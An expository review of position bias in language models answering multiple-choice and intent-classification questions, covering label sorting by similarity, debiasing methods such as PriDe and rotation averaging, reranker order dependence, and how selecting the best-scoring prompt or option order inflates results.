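All eight models improved. With 3,750 messages, sampling error is a point or two, so the choice of messages does not explain the gains. The two best tuned models closed roughly 40% to 45% of the gap between the unsorted list and the oracle.

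The results are less clear on the paper's other main claim, that tuning strengthens the primacy effect and so makes sorting more useful. Moving the correct label to the top added more points for the tuned version than for the pretrained one in Llama-2-7B (39 against 23) and Llama-3-8B (26 against 16), but fewer in Llama-2-13B (16 against 38) and Mistral-7B (29 against 36). The claim rests on the whole curve of accuracy by position, and these gains reflect only two points on that curve. Still, they suggest that the difference between tuned and pretrained versions isn't consistent across models.

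The tuned Llama-3-8B's gain can't have come only from picking the top label when the ranker had put the correct one there. The correct label came first on only 10.16% of messages, so those messages could account for at most 10.16 points of the 12-point gain. The rest must have come from messages on which the correct label was lower down. The model was right on 49% of messages overall, but the correct label was in the top ten on only 34%, so on at least 15% of all messages it chose a correct label ranked eleventh or lower.

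### Other similarity measures and other orders

The paper includes two sets of ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. In the first set, Raimondi and Gabbrielli replaced the cosine with two measures of distance between vectors. They then replaced it with a sentence encoder, a small separate model that turns a whole phrase into one vector.

| Order of the CLINC labels | Llama-3-8B, tuned | Mistral-7B, tuned |
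|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sorted by Manhattan distance | 0.374 | 0.403 |
| Sorted by Euclidean distance | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Sorted by mean cosine | 0.490 | 0.502 |
| Sorted by sentence encoder | 0.634 | 0.439 |
| Correct label first | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Llama-3-8B was as accurate with the sentence encoder's ordering as with the oracle's, even though the encoder almost certainly didn't put the correct label first on all 3,750 messages, as the oracle does by design. The oracle is therefore not an upper bound on the accuracy that reordering can achieve. It fixes the position of one label and, judging from the paper's diagrams, leaves the other 149 nearly as they were, whereas the sort rearranges the whole list, so the order of the wrong options may matter too. The model may do better when the least plausible labels come last, or when similar labels are next to each other and easier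 to compare. Alternatively, first place may not be this model's best position on every message.

Mistral-7B's results are also difficult to explain by the correct label's position alone. The encoder is separate from both models, so it must have given them the same sorted lists. Compared with the mean cosine, those lists raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 14 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 6. If only the correct label's position mattered, the encoder would have to rank labels better than Llama's vectors and worse than Mistral's. This is possible, but Mistral's vectors put the correct label first on fewer than a fifth of messages, so an encoder that ranked even worse would have had to lift Llama-3-8B to the accuracy it reaches when the correct label always comes first. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that the models' internal representations differ, but they don't report how often the encoder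 put the correct label near the top, a figure that would help settle the question.

The second set of ablations kept the cosine scores but varied the order. One variant sorted the labels in ascending order, with the most similar last, for models that favour the end of a list. Another gave the list twice, first descending and then ascending, so that the most similar label stood at both ends. This does more than reorder, because it also repeats every option. A third ranked the positions by their accuracy in the primacy test, then put the most similar label in the most accurate position, the next most similar in the second most accurate, and so on. The Llama-2 models did better with some of these variants, but descending order was best for the models that were already reasonably accurate on the unsorted list.

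The third variant weakens the claim that the method needs no labelled data. Measuring accuracy at each position requires knowing the correct answers, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe no separate set of messages for measuring it. The descending sort uses no answer key, so the claim is true of the sorting itself. But a designer must know, or guess correctly, that a model favours early options before choosing descending order, and the evidence that this order works best for some models and not others came from scores on labelled messages.

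### The case for a "performance lever"

Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that position bias is a potential "performance lever" and not only a flaw. The method requires no training, adds little computation, and works on a model that its user can't modify. They also observe that the tuned Llama-3-8B had a stronger primacy effect than the pretrained version and yet was more accurate at every position, so more bias does not always mean lower accuracy. This doesn't show that the bias helped, because tuning may have made the model both better at the task and more biased.

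The stronger argument for sorting is practical. A bank wants each customer's message to reach the right department, and the tuned Llama-3-8B got 49 in 100 right with the sorted list, compared with 37 with the unsorted one. The bank has no reason to care about the original order of the labels. An MIT team that studies the causes of position bias also includes its strategic use among its future plans, according to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models*.

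Whether 12 points is a fair estimate of the gain from sorting by similarity depends first on the unsorted list. That list has the same order for every message, which is alphabetical in the paper's diagrams, so only the intents near the top get an advantage, and they get it on every message. A fixed order can have a large effect. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), reversing the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of a model's answers on most of its image datasets, and the 36% came from a dataset with one fixed list of ten classes.

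If the fixed order happens to suit the model badly, any other order will look like an improvement. The primacy test provides most of the data needed to check this. It measures accuracy with the correct label in each of 150 positions, and the mean of those accuracies estimates what the model scores when the correct label's position carries no information. Raimondi and Gabbrielli plot the accuracies but do not report their mean. If it were 0.42 for the tuned Llama-3-8B, for example, 5 points of the 12-point gain would be due to an unlucky starting order and only 7 to the ranker.

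This has happened in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves passages from a large collection and adds them to the prompt. How well a language model uses a passage depends partly on the passage's position. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured which of five positions suited each model best, then put the passages most likely to be relevant in those positions. With one retrieval system, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 68.5% in the retriever's own order to 71.7%, a gain of 3.2 points, but only 0.7 points above the 71.0% it scored with random order. Across four models and several retrievers, no arrangement did significantly better than a random one.

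Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to misleading passages. A retriever that is good at finding relevant text also finds text that looks relevant but misleads the model, and for over 60% of questions the top ten passages included at least one that was highly distracting. Moving the top passages to favoured positions therefore helps both the relevant and the misleading ones. The same could happen with labels, since every label containing the word "card" will score higher when the message is about a card. The analogy is limited because a list of intents contains exactly one correct label and up to 149 others, most of them irrelevant to the message, while a set of passages may hold several good ones or none. Position also had a smaller effect with passages, changing accuracy by only about 5 points in controlled tests with a single relevant passage.

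Even a fair baseline would not show what the similarity scores contribute. Sorting also makes the order of the options change from message to message, and this alone could help a model that tends to overlook the bottom of a fixed list. Shuffling the scores among the options would remove their information and keep the changing order, but the paper reports no such test. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) reports a similar test on worked examples, in which those a retriever had chosen for their similarity to the message were replaced with others drawn from the same mix of classes. Accuracy fell on HWU, so the similarity itself was useful there, but accuracy hardly changed on a dataset of emotions.

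The overall figures could also hide losses. When the ranker puts the correct label low, it moves that label to a position where the model is less likely to choose it. For the tuned Llama-3-8B, the correct label was outside the top ten on 66% of CLINC messages. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by the rank of the correct label. From its totals, accuracy on that 66% could be anywhere between 23% and 74%, which could mean a serious loss or a large gain. A loss would affect customers whose wording has little in common with the official name of what they want.

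Putting the customer's message before the labels is a simpler change that might help as much. In the models Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Their prompt puts the labels first, so the model processes them without any information from the message. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a similar problem in reading-comprehension questions. Putting the passage after the options instead of before the question lowered average accuracy by over 14 points across 21 models, and repeating the options after the passage recovered 8 of those points. No one has shown that the intent prompts have the same problem, but moving the message would be easy to test and would not rely on a position preference.

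### Other methods that choose an order

Seven months before the intent study, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024), in *Rank It, Then Ask It*, proposed a more general version of the idea for tasks where a model reads a long list whose order shouldn't matter, such as counting the table rows that meet a condition or the connections of one point in a network. They give each position an exposure, which is the chance that the model will notice an item there, and each item a relevance to the question. The best order maximizes the sum of exposure times relevance. If the exposure of position i is 1/i and the three relevant items are first, third and fifth, the sum is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or 1.53. Moving them to the top three positions raises it to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83.

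A small helper model estimates the relevance, and Dehghankar and Asudeh measure exposure beforehand on a different task with known answers, counting repeated tokens. This measurement was necessary because GPT-3.5 Turbo retained the beginning of a long prompt best, while GPT-4o mini retained the middle. Sorting the items from most to least relevant gave GPT-4o mini its highest error.

Their baseline is a random order, which makes their gains easier to interpret. On a scale where random order has an error of 1 and the best possible order an error of 0, GPT-4o mini with a good helper had an error of 0.12 on the network task and between 0.02 and 0.57 on three tables. With a weak helper, the error on one table was 0.86. Each figure averages only ten runs, and the scale does not show the absolute size of the errors. Counting rows also differs from choosing an option. A model that counts rows has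 to register every relevant one, so putting those rows in good positions does not interfere with a correct answer. In a multiple-choice question, the model may pick a wrong label over the right one because the wrong label comes first.

The two models' opposite preferences show why a fixed rule such as "most similar first" may not transfer to other models. Even when a model consistently favors early options, the strength of that bias can vary with the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured position bias in Gemma 4 under ten versions of a prompt and found that its direction was reliable but its size varied about fivefold. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also had to search separately for each model and number of options to find which positions for the two leading options strengthened or weakened the bias. The trained network of Jiao and colleagues is one way to learn such preferences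 instead of assuming them.

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce position bias rather than use it, with lists as long as CLINC's. One method combines a model's answers over several shuffled orders, and the other has the model choose within small groups and then compare the winners. At 160 options, each method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points on both a question-answering task and a medical one, but required extra calls to the model. These gains aren't directly comparable with the 12 points from sorting, because the tasks and models differ. The model's preference for early options also weakened, so it depended less on the position of the correct one.

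## Exploiting a preference, cancelling it, or adding information

Reordering options can raise accuracy by exploiting the model's position preference, which means placing more of the correct answers where the model tends to answer. It can also cancel the preference, so that the model answers more questions based on content. Or the new order can add outside information, such as a ranker's estimate of which option is correct. The accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and sorting by similarity combines exploitation with outside information. A simple model of how an option gets chosen helps to separate them.

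### A bonus for every slot

A slot is a place in the list together with the letter beside it. Suppose each option has a content score, c, that measures how well it fits the question, and each slot has a bonus, b, that is the same for every question. The model picks the option with the highest c + b. If the scores are log probabilities, a bonus multiplies an option's odds by a fixed factor.

Take two options, X and Y, and let B be the first slot's advantage over the second. The model then picks X under these conditions:

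- when X comes first, if c_X − c_Y + B > 0
- when X comes second, if c_X − c_Y − B > 0

The order changes the model's answer only when the content scores are less than B apart. On those questions, the model picks whichever option comes first.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions. It gets 60 right in both orders and 10 wrong in both, and on the other 30 it picks whichever option comes first. In random order, the correct option comes first half the time, so the model gets 15 of those 30 right. If a ranker instead chooses which option goes first and is right on 70% of the 30, the model gets 21 right, and its overall accuracy rises by 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 6 points. A ranker that is right on only 40% of the 30 lowers accuracy by 3 points, even if it does very well on the other 70, because order doesn't affect whether the model gets those right.

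| Procedure | Correct among the 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 75% |
| Fixed order that happens to put the correct option first on 60% of the 30 | 18 | 78% |
| Preference cancelled, content scores right on 60% of the 30 | 18 | 78% |
| Sorted by the ranker | 21 | 81% |

Using a fixed order and cancelling the preference both score 78%, 3 points above random order. On a new test where the correct option came second on 60% of the close questions, the fixed order would score 72%, while cancelling the preference would still score 78%.

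Zheng and colleagues deliberately raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy purely by exploiting its position bias. When they moved every correct MMLU answer to A, its score rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, above the 65.3% that GPT-3.5-turbo scored with the same arrangement. In the original order, LLaMA-30B had trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points. With every correct answer at D, LLaMA-30B scored 41.2%.

The 6-point estimate assumes that the first slot wins every question that order decides. Real models are less regular. If the first slot wins 80% of those questions and the second slot wins 20%, putting the ranker's favourite first hurts on the 20%, and the gain shrinks to 3.6 points. For two options, if the ranker is equally reliable on both kinds of question, the gain over random order is

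flip rate × positional skew × (2r − 1)

where r is the share of flipping questions on which the ranker is right. In the example, that is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40. A model with many flips but no skew therefore offers a sorting method nothing to exploit.

### Position as a message from the ranker

Sorting the options makes position informative. Let v be +1 if the ranker prefers X and −1 if it prefers Y. The model given the sorted list picks X if

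c_X − c_Y + B × v > 0

This is a weighted vote between the model and the ranker. The ranker's weight is B, the preference that training happened to leave in the model. The combined system may answer more questions correctly, but the model's content scores are unchanged, so it reads each question no better than before.

When the ranker's preferred option is placed first, the model's position bias sets how much weight the ranker gets, and that weight will usually be wrong. Suppose there are two options, the ranker is right on 70% of all questions, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model's own odds are accurate, the odds of the ranker's choice should be multiplied by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A position bias that multiplies them by 1.5 gives the ranker too little weight. With a factor of 20, the model would pick the ranker's choice even when the content favoured the other option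 by 10 to 1. Sorting also discards the ranker's confidence, since a narrow preference and a near-certain one produce the same order.

Search engines provide direct evidence that models use position this way. A fast first search finds candidate passages, then a program called a reranker puts the most relevant ones at the top. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) tested models that return probabilities instead of text. In one version of the test, the model saw all the candidates in the first search's order and had to choose the most relevant. Gruber then ranked the candidates by the probabilities the model gave them.

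Shuffling the candidates removed the first search's ranking from the list. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, this lowered Drex Max's score from 0.525 to 0.180 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality. Perplexity's v1.2 model lost 0.130 and its successor 0.049, while Gemini Decision 1 hardly changed. Some of the loss may come from how Gruber handles ties, which were common: candidates with equal probabilities stay in the order of the first search.

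Gruber argues that relying on the order does no harm in a search pipeline, because the first search has already sorted the candidates. That is reasonable if only the quality of the final ranking matters and the first search stays as good as it was in the test. But most of Drex Max's 0.525 depended on the order it received, so the figure is a poor measure of its ability to judge relevance. The multiple-choice version can also understate that ability. Drex Max was the weakest of 14 models with this version on a public leaderboard that Gruber tested, but it came third when Gruber asked about each passage separately, so that order could not matter.

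Earlier rerankers had the same weakness. *ListT5* (2024) examined RankGPT-3.5, which uses GPT-3.5 to rank a list of passages. Shuffling the starting order, which came from a keyword-matching formula called BM25, lowered its score by 8.8 points on a 100-point scale. The score for ListT5's own method, which compares small groups of passages in a tournament, fell by 0.4 points.

A designer can also give the model the ranker's scores explicitly. *InsertRank* (2025) put each document's BM25 score beside it in the prompt. The average result rose from 0.334 to 0.345 on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, and from 0.480 to 0.484 on R2MED, a medical set. When the documents were shuffled, the scores still helped on BRIGHT but hurt on R2MED. A model may therefore weigh a score in its prompt as badly as it weighs position.

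Combining the two opinions outside the model avoids this problem:

total for an option = its mean log probability over balanced orders + w × the ranker's score

The designer sets w on separate labelled questions, and w = 0 gives the ordinary order-aggregated answer. This method is the fair comparison for sorting, because it uses the same ranker and model without relying on the preference. In the two-option model, sorting is the special case in which w equals B and the ranker scores its top option 1 and the other 0. A well-chosen w should therefore do at least as well as sorting. It could also correct the answers to some of the 10 questions that the model gets wrong in both orders, which sorting can't affect.

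Sorting the labels by similarity, as Raimondi and Gabbrielli did, takes one call per message, while averaging over every rotation of a list of 150 labels takes 150. But there are ways to cancel a preference that need less computation than averaging over every rotation.

### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, needs only one model call for most questions. It treats each letter's probability as the product of a content probability and a prior, which is the probability the model gives that letter regardless of the option text. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives the slot-bonus model.

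Suppose a model gives answer X a probability of 0.6 and answer Y 0.4 based on the question's content alone, and its prior is 0.7 for position A and 0.3 for position B. With X at A, the model gives A a probability of 0.78. With X at B, it gives A 0.61, so it answers A both times.

PriDe takes a small sample of questions, for example 5% of them, and tries every rotation of their options. For each letter, it averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the rotations and converts the averages back into probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.69 for A and 0.29 for B, or 0.7 and 0.3 after rescaling to add up to 1. The effect of the options' content cancels out because each option appeared beside each letter once. Averaging these estimates over the sample gives the prior for the whole test.

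The model answers each remaining question once, in its original order, and PriDe divides the letter probabilities by the prior. If Y is at A and X at B, the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 become 0.87 and 1.30, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. X, the better option based on content, now has the higher probability. PriDe doesn't use the answer key, and it averages only 1.15 model calls per four-option question. The prior combines letter preference and position preference.

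Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually already among the model's top two choices. The slot-bonus model predicts this, since a bonus can only decide close questions.

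### Averaging over rotations or multiplying by the reverse

Averaging over rotations uses the same probabilities but groups them by option. In the example, X has 0.78 in one order and 0.39 in the other, while Y has 0.22 and 0.61. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives X 0.6. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) derives the general result. If every score is a content score plus a slot bonus, each option receives every bonus once over a full set of rotations, so the bonuses add the same amount to every option and cancel.

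Averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't cancel the bonuses exactly. It gives X 0.58 in the example, and with more than two options it can occasionally change a close decision. Khan and colleagues compared averaged probabilities, averaged logarithms and a majority vote over four rotations, and found little difference in accuracy and no clear winner. With averaged logarithms, slightly fewer answers changed when the list was reversed.

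Wei and colleagues' method needs only two model calls. It shows the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option, and picks the option with the largest product. With four options, reversing the order swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C, so each option's product includes the position biases of either A and D or B and C.

Pairing A with D and B with C cancels a position preference only if the bonuses in each pair add up to the same total. If the bonuses for A to D are 3, 1, −1 and −3, each pair adds up to zero and the preference disappears. If the model favours only A, with bonuses of 3, −1, −1 and −1, A and D add up to 2 while B and C add up to −2, so options at the ends of the list keep an advantage. Ok and colleagues estimated that, on four-option tests, about half of a typical preference, measured by its standard deviation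 over the letters, remains after this pairing.

### How much accuracy averaging recovers

Khan and colleagues measured the gain from averaging probabilities over four rotations of the option list. They tested two small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, at the original 16-bit precision and with weights rounded to fewer bits. The last two columns show how often the answer from the reversed list differed from the answer from the original list and from the answer from its rotations.

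| Model | One order | Four orders averaged | Gain in points | Answers that differ, one order | Answers that differ, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 54.8% | 5.3 | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 12.6 | 64% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4% | 26.0% | 0.6 | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 71.2% | 3.8 | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 66.8% | 4.9 | 34% | 19% |

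A lucky starting order can't explain these gains, because the one-order figures are averages over balanced orders. No ranker supplied outside information either. The largest gain came in the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, which answered A 78% of the time. The 3-bit copy answered A 87% of the time, but it was close to guessing, so cancelling its preference produced almost no gain.

Averaging did not fully repair the damage from rounding. The 4-bit copy scored 47.8% with four orders, still below the original model's 49.4% with one. But averaging did make its confidence more realistic. With one order, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 68% and was right 35% of the time. After averaging, the figures were 39% and 48%. This helps anyone who wants to add its probabilities to a ranker's scores, since the sum depends on how accurate each probability is.

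A small test can make a similar gain look more certain than it is. *PageRecall*, the system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, asked each question twice more, once with the options reversed and once with them rotated, and took a majority vote over the three answers. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% because the vote changed four answers, all of them corrections. The developer had first tried the vote on 41 development questions, where it changed two answers, both corrections.

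If corrections and new errors were equally likely, all six changes would be corrections only once in 64 tries. This is some evidence that the vote helped, but it does little to show whether the true gain is 8 points or 2. It also doesn't establish why the vote helped, and the paper calls six corrections "a weak basis for a mechanism claim". The system used a commercial model with no control over random variation, so asking three times in the same order might have corrected some of the same answers. The three orders were also not balanced, and the system still chose D on 20 questions after the vote.

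### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues applied PriDe and the reversal product to the same stored probabilities from their 41 models, using the benchmarks with at least three options. A rank reversal in the table means that two models swap places when the options rotate.

| Method | Placement range | Pairs of models with a rank reversal | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in stable-wrong share |
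|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the reversal product narrowed the placement range by similar amounts. PriDe mainly changed which positions the flipping answers went to, which reduced the skew but left nearly as many flips as before. The reversal product made many answers stop changing, so fewer models swapped places.

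These results also show a limit of the slot-bonus model. If one set of bonuses applied to every question, dividing them out would make the model give the same answer in every order. PriDe left most flips in place, so much of the order effect probably differs from question to question, although errors in the estimated prior could explain some of the remaining flips. Removing the shared preference raised accuracy by half a point, while combining two orders raised it by 2.8 points even though it left part of that preference intact. Most of the benefit of combining orders therefore seems to come from averaging out effects specific to each question. Zheng and colleagues compare permutation averaging to a mixture of experts, in which each order acts as a slightly different model.

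Cancelling a preference can also lower accuracy if the preference was useful. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, averaging over rotations raised accuracy in 24 of 28 combinations of Qwen model and dataset, but it lowered one model's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The same ten land types are listed in the same order for every EuroSAT image, so a preference for the first slot is also a preference for one land type. Averaging lowered that model's accuracy on annual crops, which came first, from 55% to 36%, and raised its accuracy on pasture, further down the list, from 30% to 51%.

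The size of the overall loss is uncertain because it depends heavily on which land types the test includes. But when the researcher assigned the land types to slots at random, on a sample of 300 images, averaging raised this model's accuracy by 2 points instead of lowering it by 1. The original list had probably matched the model's preference by accident, so anyone who used it was exploiting the preference unintentionally.

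### Stable answers can be wrong

The reversal product increased the stable-wrong share by more than it increased accuracy. The model settled on a wrong option for about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping. In nine out of ten of these cases, it had already chosen that option most often, so the method mostly made an existing error consistent. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, partly because the model had already answered the flipping questions correctly in some orders. A question that goes from three correct rotations to all four adds only a quarter of a correct answer to the order-averaged total.

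Hanna and Feng compared a wider range of methods on MMLU. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest and highest flip rates of their four models when answering directly. Some methods have a flip rate of zero by design, because rotating the options can't change their final answer.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini flip rate | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B flip rate |
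|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.8% | 20.3% | 59.1% | 54.7% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 89.1% | 13.1% | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote over rotations | 82.1% | 0 by design | 61.9% | 0 by design |
| Free answer without options, then the model matches it to an option | 81.6% | 12.6% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| Free answer without options, then text similarity matches it | 46.7% | 0 by design | 37.4% | 0 by design |
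| Each option scored alone | 82.5% | 0 by design | 55.9% | 0 by design |

Reasoning improved Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points and made it almost equal across the letters, but more than half of the model's answers still changed when the options were reordered. Reasoning would therefore seem to have nearly removed the problem if judged only by the spread over letters, but to have done nothing if judged only by the flip rate. Having GPT-4.1 mini answer without seeing the options and then match its answer to one of them removed more than a third of the flips and left accuracy unchanged.

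Matching by text similarity eliminated flips, but accuracy fell sharply. A free answer often used different words from the correct option, so the matching program missed it or chose something else. Scoring each option alone prevents the model from comparing the alternatives. On the 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense by itself, this method scored 12 to 23 points lower than answering directly across the four models.

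Averaging over all rotations of the options does not make an answer independent of their starting order. Rotation keeps the same options next to each other, except where the end of the list wraps around to the beginning. According to the *AnyJev Technical Report*, reversing the list still changed 13.8% of answers on banking messages and 18.3% on newsgroup posts after this averaging.

Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, removed this remaining dependence. The method first scores each option alone and sorts by those scores, which gives the same list whatever order the options arrived in. It then averages over the rotations of that list and sorts again, repeating this up to 20 times before averaging all the rounds. The flip rate was zero for every model and benchmark, but this did not make Qwen3-1.7B more accurate on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. It scored 33.2%, the same as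 with a single average over rotations, which had a flip rate of 31.2%. The method also took more computation, since a question with 20 options could require 400 readings of the list instead of 20.

Sorting the options alphabetically before the model sees them is a much easier way to get a flip rate of zero. The model then gets the same prompt however someone shuffles the original list, so its answer can't change, but it still prefers certain slots just as strongly. Sorting by a ranker has the same effect if the ranker scores each option separately. Shuffling the input to such a system would reveal no order dependence, even though the system's gain comes from the model's preference for the slots where the ranker puts the options it scores highest. To detect that preference, an evaluator has to reorder the options after the sort.

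## When choosing the best-scoring prompt misleads

A designer who tries many option orders and keeps the best-scoring one can report a gain even if no order suits the model better than any other. One of them has to come top, and on a small test it may do so by luck. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls selection by luck "regressional" and lists it with extremal, causal and adversarial effects as one of four ways in which optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal.

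### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error. Picking the highest proxy values therefore also picks large errors, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. This happens when someone picks the best-scoring of 24 random shuffles of a test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of Goodhart effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has some error that can be selected.

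In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the observed range, but selection pushes the proxy to values where that relationship changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a numerical example. A generator has five possible outputs, and a flawed scorer gives its highest marks to two rare, poor ones. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the best-scoring of several draws raises this to as much as 0.68, because the scorer ranks the common outputs correctly. With thousands of draws, the worst of the rare outputs almost always appears and scores highest, so true quality falls to about 0.10.

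The closest example of extremal Goodhart with option order is LLaMA-30B, which scored below GPT-3.5-turbo on the original MMLU layout but above it when every correct answer was placed at A. Accuracy was a sensible way to rank the two models on the original layout, but not on the extreme one. Random shuffling rarely produces such an extreme layout, because on 200 four-option questions the share of correct answers at A averages 25% with a standard deviation of only 3 points. Extremal Goodhart therefore applies to a designer who builds a lopsided layout, but not to one who tries a few shuffles.

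Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Of the forms Manheim and Garrabrant describe, metric manipulation fits deliberate reordering best. In metric manipulation, someone changes the metric without changing what it is supposed to measure, like a teacher who alters students' grades. Moving correct answers to the position a model tends to choose likewise raises its score without improving its ability. Wahi reports a similar case from a working system in which one model judged another's explanations. A prompt change led the system to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

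The adversarial variety needs a second party with goals of its own, such as the banks in Goodhart's original case. A language model answering multiple-choice questions usually isn't such a party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term for a system that actively manipulates the proxy, and judges the models in its experiments too weak to do so. But the people around the model can have conflicting goals. If a buyer always picks the product with the highest score on a public test, a supplier has a reason to tune its option order to that test. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.

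### How much luck can add

The regressional error is easy to estimate for option order. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model's answer flips with option order on 60 of them (30%). The other 140 add no variation. If each shuffle gives the model an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the 60, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.9 questions, which is 1.9 points of accuracy on the whole test.

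The highest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 24 shuffles should therefore beat the average shuffle by about 3.8 points, even though the model is no better at the task and no shuffle has a lasting advantage. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of shuffles and questions, again with a 30% flip rate.

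| Shuffles tried | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 24 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |

In practice, the candidates may also differ in quality. Suppose a designer compares 24 prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test adds the same 1.9 points of noise. The winner will score about 4.2 points above the average prompt, but only about 0.9 points of that lead will come from higher true accuracy. Choosing the winner is still right, since no other prompt has a higher expected accuracy, but it would be a mistake to report its test score as the accuracy to expect.

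In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) found that almost all of one prompt's gain disappeared in this way. They searched automatically for a prompt with which Gemini 2.0 Flash could detect hate speech, testing each candidate on at most 160 examples. The prompt tuned for accuracy had an error rate of 8.7% during the search, compared with 17.5% for a simple handwritten question. On new examples, the rates were 14.1% and 14.5%. A second search, which also penalised prompts to which a language model assigned low probability, selected "Is this hate speech?" This prompt had a higher error rate than the first during the search (13.1%) but a lower one on new examples (11.2%).

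Researchers can make the same mistake when they adjust prompts by hand. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) wrote two prompts asking GPT-4.1 to solve planning problems, adjusting one to score as high as possible on ten tasks and the other to score as low as possible. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked the model to narrate a story in which the plan unfolds. GPT-4.1 solved 80% with the story prompt and 30% with the step-by-step prompt. Silver doubts that a reviewer could tell from the wording which prompt had been adjusted to score high.

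With ten tasks, luck alone could produce a gap that wide. If a dozen equally good prompts each had a 55% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, the best and worst would differ by about 50 percentage points on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which would narrow the gap, so Silver's two prompts may well differ in quality too, but ten tasks are too few to tell. Silver objects to prompt engineering only when it is done on the test set, and recommends tuning on separate validation questions and reporting how the tuning was done. Silver also relays a colleague's suggestion that papers report results for a paraphrase of each prompt.

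Even 200 examples, a common number in automatic prompt search, can be too few to identify the best prompt. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) looked for short texts that would help GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predict positive or negative film reviews. They needed between 1,000 and 2,000 reviews for an even chance of finding one of the best prompts. Missing the best prompt may make little difference to performance if many others are nearly as good, but it makes the winner's wording weak evidence about what the model responds to.

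### What fresh questions leave in place

Testing on new questions removes the error from luck. If the best of 24 random shuffles scored 68.8% and the average was 65%, the designer should expect 65% from shuffling new questions. Testing on new questions does not remove a real position effect if the new answer key has the same pattern as the old one.

The model from the earlier 100-question example scores 77%, 65%, 62% or 56% when every correct answer is at A, B, C or D, respectively. Suppose the test's writers put 40% of the correct answers third and 20% in each of the other places. The model's expected score is 64.4% in the original order and 67.4% if the designer moves the third option to the top of every list. This 3-point gain will persist however many new questions the designer collects from the same writers, because they will keep putting more of the correct answers third. On a test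 with equal numbers of correct answers in each place, the model's expected score would be 65% with either order.

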